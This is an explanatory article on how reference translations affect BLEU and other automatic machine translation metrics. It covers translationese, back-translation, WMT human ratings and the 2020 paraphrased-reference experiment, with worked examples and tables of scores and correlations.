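# How reference quality and diversity affect BLEU and other automatic metrics in machine translation and dialogue

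## How BLEU uses a reference, and how metrics are tested

Developers of machine translation systems, which automatically translate text from one language into another, repeatedly need to check whether a change to the training data or the model has improved the output. Bilingual readers can judge this, but they are slow and expensive, so since the early 2000s developers have relied on automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations numerically. Most of these metrics measure how closely the system's output, called the *candidate*, resembles a human translation of the same sentences, called the *reference*. The best known is BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which a team at IBM introduced in 2002. Researchers who build dialogue systems later adopted it to score replies in conversation.

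A reference is one correct answer among many. Papineni (2002), BLEU's first author, wrote that there is "no single gold standard" for a translation. Most later criticism of automatic scores focused on the metrics, but Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) argued in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that the way people produce references can change which system ranks first, whichever metric is used. Judging that argument requires knowing how BLEU scores a translation against a reference and which statistics researchers use to decide whether to trust a metric.

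### The BLEU formula

BLEU is based on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explained in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that this requires a numerical measure of closeness and a set of good human translations. The translations are a one-time expense, and once a laboratory has them, it can score a new system in seconds.

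BLEU compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words ("the bells fell" is a 3-gram). For each n from 1 to 4, it computes the n-gram precision, p<sub>n</sub>, which is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Single-word matches mostly reflect whether the candidate has the right content, and longer matches reflect whether the words are in a natural order.

A candidate can get high plain precision by repeating words from the reference. *BLEU Deconstructed* (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013) illustrates this with the reference "there is a cat on the blue mat" and the candidate "there there there is is is a cat". All eight words in the candidate occur in the reference, so its precision is 8/8. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so that a word or phrase earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Only one "there" and one "is" now count, and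 the precision drops to 4/8.

Clipping does nothing about candidates that are too short. The two-word candidate "there is" has a perfect 1-gram precision against the same reference. BLEU deals with this through a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the total length of the candidates, c, and the total length of the references, r:

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

For "there is", with two words against eight, the penalty is exp(−3), which multiplies the score by about 0.05. Candidates that run too long need no penalty of their own, because the extra words already lower the precisions. The full score is the penalty times the geometric mean of the four precisions:

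BLEU = BP × (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × p<sub>3</sub> × p<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. (Where a sentence has several references, BLEU clips at the largest count in any one of them and uses the reference length closest to the candidate's.)

BLEU also pools its counts over the whole test set before dividing. If one sentence has 4 matching 4-grams out of 6 and another has none out of 7, the pooled precision is 4/13. Pooling matters because a geometric mean is zero if any factor is zero, and a single sentence often has no 4-gram in common with its reference. Over a thousand sentences, a working system will have some matches. To score single sentences, researchers usually add a small amount to the counts, which is called smoothing. Song and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to choose the amount.

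### One sentence, two references

Freitag and colleagues give the example of a newspaper headline, "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". An ordinary German translation keeps the English order and begins with the bells. A linguist who reworded that translation put the churches first. Both translations are correct. A simplified English version of the example shows how the difference in order affects BLEU.

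Reference A is "the bells fell silent because the churches face problems". Reference B is "the churches face problems so the bells no longer ring". Two systems produce these candidates:

- Candidate 1: "the bells fell silent because the churches have problems"
- Candidate 2: "the churches face trouble so the bells no longer ring"

Each candidate differs from one of the references by one word, and a reader would struggle to say which is better. The table gives the 1-gram to 4-gram precisions and the resulting score without smoothing.

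| | Against reference A | Against reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 8/9, 6/8, 5/7, 4/6: BLEU 75 | 5/9, 2/8, 0/7, 0/6: BLEU 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 5/10, 3/9, 1/8, 0/7: BLEU 0 | 9/10, 7/9, 5/8, 3/7: BLEU 66 |

Candidate 1 scores 75 points higher than candidate 2 with reference A, but 66 points lower with reference B. The zeros exaggerate the gap but do not cause the reversal. If we add 1 to every numerator and denominator, the simplest form of smoothing, candidate 1 still leads by 78 to 28 with reference A and trails by 22 to 70 with reference B.

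In the example, half or more of each candidate's single words match even the "wrong" reference. The score drops because of the longer n-grams, which depend on the order of the clauses. It also depends on where a mismatch falls in the sentence. Each candidate departs from the nearer reference at one word, but "trouble" in candidate 2 is near the middle and breaks four 4-grams, while "have" in candidate 1 is next to last and breaks two. This difference in position is unrelated to quality, yet it accounts for most of the difference between 66 and 75.

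### The size of a score and the order of systems

References change the size of scores, which is mostly harmless. If a new set of references cuts every system's BLEU in half, the system that scored highest still does. (But you can't tell which of two systems is better from a BLEU of 40 on one test set and a BLEU of 30 on another.) This effect on size is easily confused with the claim that references change the order of systems, which matters because developers use the order to decide which system to keep.

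Two systems in Freitag and colleagues' data show both effects. In a 2019 English–German competition, a system from Facebook scored 43.6 BLEU against the ordinary reference and a system labelled MSRA scored 46.0. Against a thoroughly reworded version of the same reference, Facebook's system scored 15.1 and MSRA's 14.2. The rewording lowered both scores by about two thirds and reversed their order. The drop alone is unimportant, but the new order agreed with the human raters, who had put Facebook's system first.

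The bells example does not show that such flips are common. A test set has many sentences (1,997 in the 2019 competition), and the translator's wording will happen to suit one system in some of them and its rival in others. These accidents largely cancel out when BLEU pools its counts, unless the systems are so close that chance determines their order. References can reverse a larger difference only if they consistently favor one kind of wording and the systems differ in how much they use it.

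Before neural networks took over, rule-based translation programs, built on hand-written grammars and dictionaries, competed with statistical ones that learned from translated text. The rule-based programs produced less common wordings, and Freitag and colleagues note that metrics could score these lower even when they were fluent and accurate. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) suggest that this may explain BLEU's poor agreement with human raters in most years from 2006 to 2012. Although BLEU itself hardly changed in that time, the mix of systems did, and by 2016 few rule-based programs were left in the competition.

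### The human ratings

Researchers test a metric by checking whether it ranks systems in the same order as human raters, whose order they treat as correct. They call this *meta-evaluation*. Most of the data come from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams submit systems that all translate the same texts and raters judge the output. Since 2007, WMT has also run a shared task in which metric developers score the same output and the organisers measure how well the scores agree with the raters.

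The raters' method has changed several times. For some years WMT asked them to rank translations against each other. The data that WMT26 (2026) lists from past metrics tasks contain such rankings for 2008 to 2015 and then three newer kinds of rating:

- **Direct Assessment (DA)** asks for one number. The rater sees a translation and moves a slider between 0 and 100 according to how well it conveys the meaning. Raters differ in how generously they use the scale, so WMT standardised each person's scores before it averaged them. In 2019 it typically collected 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system.
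- **Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)** asks experts to mark each error and give it a category and a severity. The rater gives no overall score. A formula computes one from the errors, generally taking off 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.
- **Error Span Annotation (ESA)** is a compromise. The rater marks minor and major errors without putting them into categories, then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100.

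In 2025, WMT used ESA for fourteen language pairs and MQM for two (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For 2026, the organisers chose contrastive ESA, a variant in which the rater sees three systems' translations of the same text side by side.

These ratings are the best standard available, but they are noisy. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had different professional translators rate the same English–Japanese output. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points out of 100 when the screen showed one translation at a time, and by 17 when it showed three. Showing three also cut the rating time per translated paragraph from 78 seconds to 54. In both set-ups, raters who scored the same translation again differed from their own earlier score by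 about 10 points. Averages over hundreds of texts are much steadier, but the "right" score for a single text is rather uncertain.

In the 2019 DA ratings, some raters compared the translation with the source sentence and others compared it with the reference. Raters who work from the reference may come to favor translations that resemble it, as the metric does. Their agreement with the metric is then weaker evidence that the metric measures translation quality.

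### Measuring agreement

Researchers test metrics at two levels. At the *segment level*, they check whether a metric's scores separate good translations of a single sentence or paragraph from bad ones. At the *system level*, they average the scores over a test set (or, for BLEU, pool the counts) and check whether the results separate good systems from bad ones. The argument about references mainly concerns the system level.

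Kendall's tau is the statistic that Freitag and colleagues rely on most. It looks at every possible pair of systems. A pair is concordant if the metric and the raters agree on which system is better, and discordant if they disagree:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a random order gives 0 on average. Say the raters order four systems W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and BLEU gives them 31, 33, 28 and 20. BLEU orders five of the six pairs as the raters do and reverses only W and X, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If a new set of references changes the scores to 12, 11, 9 and 7, every score falls by more than half, but tau rises to 1.

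Pairwise accuracy expresses the same thing more directly, as the share of pairs that the metric ranks correctly. In the example, it rises from 5/6, about 83%, to 100%. Without ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so a tau of 0 corresponds to an accuracy of 50%. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that ties are rare at the system level, where each score is an average over many translations. At the segment level, ties are a problem, and WMT25 used a version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for them.

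Pairwise accuracy counts a pair of systems that the raters could barely separate as much as a pair with a huge gap. *Soft pairwise accuracy* corrects for this by using statistical significance. A metric gets full credit for a pair when it separates the two systems about as confidently as the human ratings do, and less credit the further apart the two confidence levels are. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, lists soft pairwise accuracy as the official system-level measure of WMT26. The official segment-level measure was Pairwise Difference Pearson, which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) introduced. It takes the differences in score between translations of the same text and correlates the metric's differences with the human ones. Correlating raw scores across all texts would let a metric do well just by distinguishing easy texts from hard ones.

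BLEU does far worse on single sentences than on whole systems. On 10,278 pairs of translations from WMT data of 2009 to 2011, Song and colleagues found a tau of 0.21 for smoothed BLEU, which means that it picked the better translation about 61 times in 100. A variant that used only single words, and measured how many of the reference's words the candidate recovered, did better, with 0.27. The long n-grams that make BLEU so sensitive to the order of clauses were doing harm here. On whole systems from the 2008 competition BLEU's rank correlation averaged 0.80. (That figure is Spearman's rho, a related statistic on the same scale, and comes from different data, so only the rough contrast counts.)

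### Why a wide field makes a metric look good

A high system-level correlation can hide a metric's errors among the best systems. Suppose seven of ten systems are clearly worse than the other three. A metric orders the seven correctly and places them below the top three, but reverses the order of the top three. It gets 42 of the 45 pairs right, so tau is 0.87 and pairwise accuracy is 93%. These scores are high because the easy pairs far outnumber the hard ones. Among the top three, the only systems anyone would consider using, tau is −1.

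Freitag and colleagues note that their test data, from the 2019 English–German competition, covered 22 systems of widely differing quality, so any metric that can distinguish the strongest from the weakest will do well on it. Small increases in tau can therefore reflect larger improvements in ranking systems of similar quality. The 22 systems form 231 pairs, and correcting the order of one pair raises tau by less than 0.01.

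Pearson's correlation, WMT's official statistic from 2014 for some years, is also sensitive to outliers. It measures how closely the points on a plot of metric scores against human scores follow a straight line, and one point far from the rest can determine that line almost by itself. Mathur and colleagues checked the 2019 data for outliers by measuring how far each system's human score lay from the median, in units of a robust measure of spread, and dropped systems more than 2.5 units away. For English–German, this removed two bad systems out of 22, and BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation of YiSi-1, a metric that compares meanings through a neural language model, fell only from 0.99 to 0.92. BLEU and YiSi-1 had looked about equally good when the two bad systems were included. YiSi-2, which compares the candidate with the source and uses no reference, fell the most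 of the three, from 0.92 to −0.01.

Outliers do not always inflate a metric's correlation with human scores. When Mathur and colleagues removed the outlier, BLEU's correlation barely changed for Lithuanian–English. It rose from 0.83 to 0.97 for Gujarati–English, because BLEU had scored that outlier too high.

Papineni and colleagues reported that BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges on Chinese–English translation, and 0.98 on Arabic–English. Each figure rested on five "systems", two of which were human translators. This was not a hard test, because professional translations were easy to distinguish from the machine output of 2002.

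The natural remedy is to look only at the best systems, as the organisers of the 2019 metrics task did. For seven of 18 language pairs, the correlation with human ratings shrank as they dropped the weaker systems, and it was near zero or negative when four were left. Mathur and colleagues doubted that this showed metrics fail on strong systems, as many readers had concluded, because a correlation over four points is very unstable. For German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the raters on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1. When they moved a fixed-size window along the whole range of systems, they found no consistent link between the quality of the systems and the reliability of the metrics. So a test of references on a full field of systems is too easy, and a test on the best four, which form only six pairs, can make a metric look good or bad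 by chance.

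## Translationese: how ordinary reference translations favour some systems

Ordinary references are likely to favor one kind of wording consistently, because they are translations, and translated text differs from text originally written in the same language. Linguists call these differences *translationese*, a word Martin Gellerstam used in a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English.

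Some features of translationese come from the source language. A translator working from English tends to keep the English word order and choose the most direct equivalent of each word, which linguists call *interference*. Whatever the source language, translators also tend to simplify, prefer conventional grammar and spell out what the original left implicit.

These traces are strong enough for a simple program to detect. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, used speeches from the European Parliament, some originally in English and some translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish. They split the speeches into chunks of about 2,000 words and counted only 300 function words, such as "the" and "therefore", so that their classifier could not rely on topic. It correctly sorted 96.7% of the chunks into translated and original. Given only translated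 chunks, it identified the source language of 92.7%, compared with 20% by guessing. "Therefore" was almost twice as common in the translations as in the originals, and "he" was less than half as common.

A classifier trained on translations from Italian was also about 91% accurate on translations from French. When either the training or the test texts were translated from Finnish, accuracy was mostly near 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Much of what marks a text as a translation therefore comes from its particular source language. This matters for automatic scoring because a translation system works from the same source sentence as the human translator, so its output can show the same traces of the source language.

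### From the translator to the score

According to the argument that translationese distorts scores, translators follow the structure of the source when they write references. A system that translates literally follows that structure too, so its output shares more n-grams with the reference than a more natural translation does. The more natural translation therefore scores lower, even if readers prefer it. Word order probably matters most, because two translators who keep the order of the source will often write the same four-word sequence, while two who abandon it may do so in different ways, as the headline about the Harlem churches showed.

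Some direct evidence supports the start of this chain, but it is thin. Popović (2019), a translator and machine translation researcher, reported in *On reducing translation shifts in translations intended for MT evaluation* that she translated more literally when she knew the result would be used to evaluate a system, although nobody had told her to. She never split or merged sentences, kept passives and the order of phrases where she could, and usually chose the more common synonym. The results were "often stylistically flawed but grammatically correct and accurate". This is one person's recollection, and Popović found no public information on whether WMT's translators knew what their work was for.

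The rest of the chain is easier to test because of how WMT used to build its test sets. From 2014, the organisers typically took about 1,500 sentences from English news and 1,500 from news in the other language, had translators translate each set into the opposite language, and used all 3,000 pairs for both directions. When systems translated from English into German, the references were therefore translations in the English-original half of the test set, but natural German paired with translated English sources in the German-original half. If the argument is right, a change that makes a system's German more natural should raise BLEU only on the German-original half, while human raters should see an improvement on both.

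### Automatic post-editing

An automatic post-editing program rewrites the output of a translation system. Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019), in *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, built one to turn translationese into natural German. They machine-translated 216.5 million sentences of German news into English and back, then trained a model to recover each original sentence from its round-trip version. In the headline "Obama receives Netanyahu", the translation system had used the German verb for receiving a parcel, and the post-editing model replaced it with the verb for receiving a guest.

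On the 2014 to 2017 test sets, post-editing raised one system's average BLEU from 27.7 to 33.3 on the German-original half but lowered it from 33.1 to 29.8 on the English-original half. Crowd workers rated the output for 2016 and 2017. On the English-original sentences of 2016, post-editing lowered BLEU from 38.2 to 32.2, but the fluency rating rose from 4.49 to 4.59 out of 5 and the accuracy rating from 94.4% to 95.0%.

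These gains are small. When the researchers applied the same post-editing model to a stronger system's output, fluency on those sentences hardly changed (4.64 to 4.63), while BLEU fell from 38.7 to 32.9. A developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the model. The experiment is weak evidence that people preferred the edited German, but good evidence that BLEU can drop steeply when people see no decline.

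Some of the drop may have nothing to do with naturalness, since almost any rewriting will break up n-grams that used to match. Freitag and colleagues also trained a model in the opposite direction, to turn natural German into round-trip German. It lowered average BLEU on the English-original half from 33.1 to 30.6, which suggests that rewriting itself can lower the score. But this model, which was meant to make the German less natural, still scored 0.8 points higher on that half than the one meant to improve it. On the German-original half, it scored 8.2 points lower than the other model.

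### Back-translation

Developers train translation systems on parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. Such text is scarce, so developers often create more through *back-translation*. To improve an English–German system, they take ordinary German text, have a German–English system translate it into English, and add the resulting pairs to the training data. The machine-made English may be clumsy, but the system learns to produce the German, which is natural.

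*On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2019) compared systems with and without back-translation in four translation directions, using 500 sentences from each half of the test set. Professional translators rated the output against the source sentence, so similarity to the reference could not influence them. The table shows how much back-translation changed each score, with the ratings standardised as at WMT.

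| | Original source: BLEU, translated reference | Original source: raters | Translated source: BLEU, natural reference | Translated source: BLEU, translated reference | Translated source: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +2.3 | +0.11 |
| German–English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | −2.4 | +0.07 |
| English–Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.9 | +0.10 |
| Russian–English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | −5.7 | +0.09 |

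On original sources, the raters preferred back-translation in all four directions, but BLEU fell in three of them. On translated sources with natural references, BLEU rose by 6 to 10 points, but the improvement the raters saw was on average less than half as large as on original sources.

Many researchers had suspected that back-translation only helps with translated input, because it trains a system on artificial source sentences. Edunov and colleagues tested this by having translators translate the references back into the source language. They gave the systems these translations as input and kept the references the same. BLEU rose by similar amounts for both systems, by 6.0 points without back-translation and 6.9 with it in English–German. Translated input is easier for any system, so it cannot explain the large gains in the table.

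Changing the reference does explain these differences. Each translated source had two possible references, the natural original and a fresh human translation. The two BLEU columns for translated sources show scores for the same output and differ only in the reference used. In Russian–English, back-translation was 8.5 points ahead with the natural reference and 5.7 points behind with the translated one. Differences of a point or two on 500 sentences may be chance, but a swing of 14 points is too large for that.

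This supports the causal chain, with one qualification. Edunov and colleagues found that back-translation brought English–German output closer to natural German without moving it away from translationese. They trained one language model on the output of a system with back-translation and another on the output of a system without it, then measured each model's perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts a text. With back-translation, perplexity fell from 82.2 to 57.4 on natural German, but only from 37.2 to 36.8 on translated German. On this account, translated references mostly fail to reward natural output, which is a milder fault than penalising it.

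Other metrics had the same problem. For English–German sentences originally written in English, none of TER, BEER, METEOR and BERTScore favoured back-translation, even though BERTScore compares words through a neural language model and does not need exact matches. However, native speakers who compared 100 pairs of German translations without seeing the source found the back-translation system more fluent in 50 cases and less fluent in 33.

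The researchers worked at Facebook, which used back-translation in its competition entries, but WMT's human ratings support their finding. Facebook's 2018 English–German system came first in the human evaluation and sixth by BLEU. Of the 16 systems, it had the highest BLEU on German-original sentences and the tenth highest on English-original ones. In 2019, Facebook's entry again came first in the human evaluation, and eighth by BLEU.

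### When the source is itself a translation

If WMT had kept only the German-original half, the references would have been natural, but the input would have been translated text, which is simpler than original text and easier to translate. Because this makes the task itself easier, it can mislead human raters as well as metrics. Real users also rarely need to translate something back into the language it came from.

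The issue became pressing when *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a Microsoft system had reached human parity, defined as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. Half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in the test set had been translated from English.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked two professional translators and three other bilingual evaluators to rank translations by Microsoft, Google and humans. On sentences originally in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than Microsoft's, scoring 1.94 against 1.20. On sentences originally in English, Microsoft's scored higher, 1.06 against 0.77, but the difference was not significant. The Chinese originals also had a richer vocabulary than the translated Chinese, with a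 13% higher ratio of different words to total words in samples of equal length.

Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, found the same pattern in Microsoft's own ratings. The human translation led the best Microsoft system by 67.1 to 64.8 on Chinese originals and trailed it by 70.0 to 73.8 on translated Chinese. They also pointed out a weakness in the definition of parity. A small test often fails to find a real difference, so it can produce "parity" by accident, and Microsoft's raters had seen only 92 different sentences of Chinese origin. (Graham and colleagues had doubts about the re-evaluation by Toral's team too, because it used few raters, who often disagreed.)

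Translated sources inflated scores in other cases too. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) split the WMT human ratings from 2016 to 2018 by the source text's original language. In all 17 translation directions, the best system scored lower on original sources than on the full test set. The difference ranged from 0.1 points out of 100 for Russian–English in 2018 to 13.4 for English–Turkish in 2017.

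The effect on system rankings was smaller. For English–Finnish in 2018, tau between the full ranking and the ranking on original sources was only 0.30, but it was 0.97 when Zhang and Toral counted systems as tied if the ratings could not reliably separate them, so most of the changes in order were between systems of similar rated quality. The largest change was in Russian–English in 2016, where PROMT's rule-based system rose from fifth to joint first when only original sources counted.

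Graham and colleagues compared the system rankings from the two halves of each test set and found that BLEU rankings were less stable than human ones. For human ratings, the Pearson correlation between the halves was usually above 0.9 and never below 0.70. For BLEU, it was as low as 0.11, in a Turkish–English competition with only six systems. The two problems overlap here because the halves differ in both their sources and their references.

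Graham and colleagues recommended dropping translated sources, and from 2019 WMT used only sentences originally written in the source language. This made the test more realistic and removed an advantage machines had over people, but it also made every reference a translation. Freitag and colleagues had proposed keeping both halves and reporting them separately so that improvements in naturalness would stay visible. The 2019 English–German data, on which they later tested reworded references, has no references originally written in German.

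### One translator or another

Translators share a tendency towards translationese, but they also differ a great deal from one another. Popović (2020), in *On the differences between human translations*, compared three Croatian translations of the same 1,011 English sentences, one by a professional and two by crowd workers. She used each in turn as the reference for Google Translate and Bing Translator. Google led Bing by 41.9 BLEU to 34.9 with the professional's translation, but the two were nearly level with the crowd translations, at 32.9 to 32.6 and 29.5 to 29.6. On CharacTER, a metric that counts character edits, Google did better with the professional reference and Bing did better with both crowd references.

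A seven-point lead would normally be enough to choose a system, but this one depended on who had translated the test set. Popović collected no human ratings of the two systems, so there is no way to know which reference led to the correct ranking. The professional's translation is not necessarily more reliable. If that translator had consulted Google Translate, for instance, Google would have had an unfair advantage.

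The back-translation experiment includes a similar case in which both sets of references were professional translations. Edunov and colleagues commissioned new translations of single sentences, while WMT's translators had worked on whole documents. On the English-original sentences, the English–German system without back-translation scored 1.4 BLEU points higher than the one with it against the new references, but 1.2 points lower against WMT's. Changing the translators was enough to reverse the ranking, and gaps of this size are common between competing systems.

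### Are large language models still literal?

The systems tested in the experiments of 2018 to 2020 are now out of date, and large language models do much of the work of specialised translation systems. These models learn mostly from ordinary text and write somewhat more naturally, but *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found that they still produced unnatural translations. Asked to translate "suffer night blindness" into Chinese, a model used a literal equivalent of "suffer" that Chinese speakers do not normally use for an illness. The paper traces the problem to fine-tuning on examples of translation, which may teach a model to stick too closely to the source. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites evidence that language models write more varied text than specialised systems, but that their output remains easy to tell from human writing.

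The broadest comparison is *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), which covers 54 languages. Both specialised systems and language models translated significantly more literally than people, though recent language models had narrowed the gap considerably. When the models revised their own translations, the results became less literal with every round.

These findings mean the old mismatch could return. If two developers start from the same model and only one adds a round of revision, their output could now differ in literalness. With an ordinary reference, the revised version may well get the lower BLEU score, as post-edited output did in 2019, even if readers like it at least as much.

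## The 2020 experiment with paraphrased references

Until 2020, researchers who wanted to test English–German systems against natural German had to use sentences whose English source was itself a translation. Freitag and colleagues wanted natural text in both languages, with English as journalists had written it and German that did not follow the English phrasing. They had linguists reword existing reference translations, then checked whether this brought BLEU's ranking of systems closer to that of human raters.

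The experiment used WMT's 2019 English–German competition, which had the most entries that year and the most highly rated output. WMT had already collected the raters' scores and the systems' translations of all 1,997 test sentences. Since these stayed the same, any change in how BLEU ranked the systems had to come from the references.

### Collecting the references

The official WMT reference was literal because the organisers asked translation agencies for a literal translation. *Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reprints their instructions to "translate as literally as possible", as long as the result is fluent, and not to merge sentences.

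Freitag and colleagues began by buying a second ordinary translation from a professional service. Ten experienced linguists, all native speakers of German, shared the work equally. They could not use dictionaries, databases of earlier translations or machine translation, and their software blocked copying from the source field and pasting into the target field. These restrictions kept them from borrowing the wording of a system that would later be scored against their translation. WMT's translators had worked through each article in order, but Freitag and colleagues shuffled the sentences so that several linguists would contribute to each article and no one person's habits would dominate it. The drawback was that the linguists translated each sentence without its context.

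Other linguists from the same service then paraphrased both translations. In a pilot on 100 sentences, the researchers asked only for paraphrases, and the linguists made small changes that barely affected the metric scores. The researchers then gave new instructions to paraphrase "as much as possible" without changing the meaning. The linguists were to read the sentence several times, note its key concepts, write their own version without looking at the original, compare the two, and change any phrases that were still too similar. The researchers also suggested starting the sentence at a different point, using as many synonyms as possible, and changing the structure.

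Freitag and colleagues asked for different wording and did not mention natural German in the instructions. They expected that thorough rewording would remove the traces of English.

### Accuracy ratings and system rankings

Such drastic rewording can distort the meaning, so the researchers had three people rate from 0 to 100 how accurately every reference sentence conveyed the English source. The researchers also used these ratings to build three composite references. One took the highest-rated version of each sentence from the two translations, another from the two paraphrases, and the third from all four texts.

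The table gives each reference's average rating and the tau between BLEU's ranking of the 22 systems and the raters' ranking. The last column converts tau into the approximate number of system pairs, out of 231, that BLEU put in the wrong order.

| Reference | Accuracy rating | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT reference | 85.3 | 0.72 | 32 |
| WMT reference, paraphrased | 81.8 | 0.79 | 24 |
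| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 | 28 |
| Second translation, paraphrased | 80.8 | 0.77 | 27 |
| Better of the two translations | 92.8 | 0.78 | 25 |
| Better of the two paraphrases | 89.1 | 0.78 | 25 |
| Best of all four | 95.3 | 0.79 | 24 |

The ratings of the composites are somewhat too high. The same ratings were used to select the sentences and to score the composites, so a sentence that raters had overrated by chance was more likely to be included.

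Paraphrasing the WMT reference lowered its accuracy rating by 3.5 points, but BLEU then ranked about eight more pairs of systems correctly. Freitag and colleagues concluded that a more accurate reference does not necessarily give more reliable scores. They also suspected that the raters had scored the paraphrases unfairly low, because a translation that keeps the source's word order is easier to check.

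However, the improvement from 0.72 to 0.79 starts from the worst reference in the table. The second translation reached a tau of 0.76 without paraphrasing, and paraphrasing it added only 0.01, or about one pair. Picking the better of the two ordinary translations gave 0.78. Among the references without paraphrases, tau rose with the accuracy rating, so accuracy seems to matter. But the paraphrased WMT reference did as well as any composite despite its low rating.

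In 2019, Freitag and colleagues had expected that scoring against several references would reduce the bias towards translationese, but BLEU reached only 0.75 with both ordinary translations as references.

### The seven best systems

Most of the 231 pairs are easy, so the researchers also looked at the systems raters ranked highest. The table lists the top seven with their standardised and raw human scores and their BLEU scores against three of the references.

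| System | Human score, standardised | Human score, raw | BLEU, WMT reference | BLEU, better of two translations | BLEU, paraphrased WMT reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.347 | 90.3 | 43.6 | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Microsoft, sentence and document | 0.311 | 93.0 | 44.8 | 42.1 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft, document | 0.296 | 92.6 | 44.8 | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA) | 0.214 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 42.1 | 14.2 |
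| UCAM | 0.213 | 88.7 | 44.1 | 40.4 | 14.2 |
| NEU | 0.208 | 89.6 | 44.6 | 40.8 | 14.0 |
| MLLP | 0.189 | 87.5 | 42.4 | 38.3 | 13.3 |

With the WMT reference, BLEU agrees with the standardised human scores on 12 of the 21 pairs and disagrees on eight, with one tie. It puts MSRA first and Facebook sixth. With the paraphrase, it agrees on 19 pairs and ties on two, and puts Facebook first. The improvement is much clearer than on the full field.

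Part of the improvement depends on how WMT processed the ratings. Barrault and colleagues warned that Facebook came first on the standardised scores but two Microsoft systems had higher raw averages. Against the raw averages, BLEU gets 13 pairs right and seven wrong with the WMT reference, and 15 right and four wrong with the paraphrase. The improvement remains but is much smaller. The ratings also could not reliably separate MSRA, UCAM and NEU, so the order of those three is weak evidence about the quality of any reference.

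The reversal between Facebook and MSRA does not have this weakness. Facebook was ahead of MSRA on both kinds of human score, and its lead in standardised scores was statistically significant. When the same raters scored whole documents, Facebook led again, by 82.6 to 78.6. BLEU therefore ranked the two systems correctly with the paraphrase, which put Facebook ahead by 0.9 points, but incorrectly with the WMT reference, which put MSRA ahead by 2.4.

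Scoring against the better of the two ordinary translations also put Facebook first, by only 0.1 points. It ordered 18 of the 21 pairs as the standardised scores did, and the raters could not reliably separate the systems in the two pairs it got wrong. Replacing the WMT sentences that had the lower rating reduced MSRA's score by 3.9 points and Facebook's by only 1.3, so much of MSRA's lead came from its output's resemblance to one particular translation.

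### Other metrics and the 2018 competition

The researchers repeated the comparison with five more metrics and, for all but one, with data from the 2018 competition. METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, chrF compares sequences of characters, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference. The other two are the neural metrics BERTScore and YiSi-1. The table gives tau for each.

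| Metric | 2019: WMT reference | 2019: better of two translations | 2019: paraphrased WMT reference | 2019: better of two paraphrases | 2018: WMT reference | 2018: paraphrased WMT reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| TER | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| METEOR | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
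| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

(The paper gives BLEU's tau for the better of the two paraphrases as 0.78 in one place and 0.79 in another.)

In 2019, the paraphrased WMT reference improved every metric except TER, which stayed at 0.71 and fell to 0.67 with the better of the two paraphrases. Freitag and colleagues did not explain the exception. Perhaps when a reference has an entirely different structure, almost any candidate needs rewriting from start to finish, so the number of edits is a poor measure of its quality.

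The neural metrics improved about as much as BLEU did, so the problem is not limited to exact word matching. But for every metric except BLEU, the better of the two ordinary translations did at least as well as the paraphrased WMT reference, and for BLEU it was only 0.01 behind. The 2019 correlations are therefore good evidence that the WMT reference was poor, but only weak evidence that fixing it requires paraphrasing.

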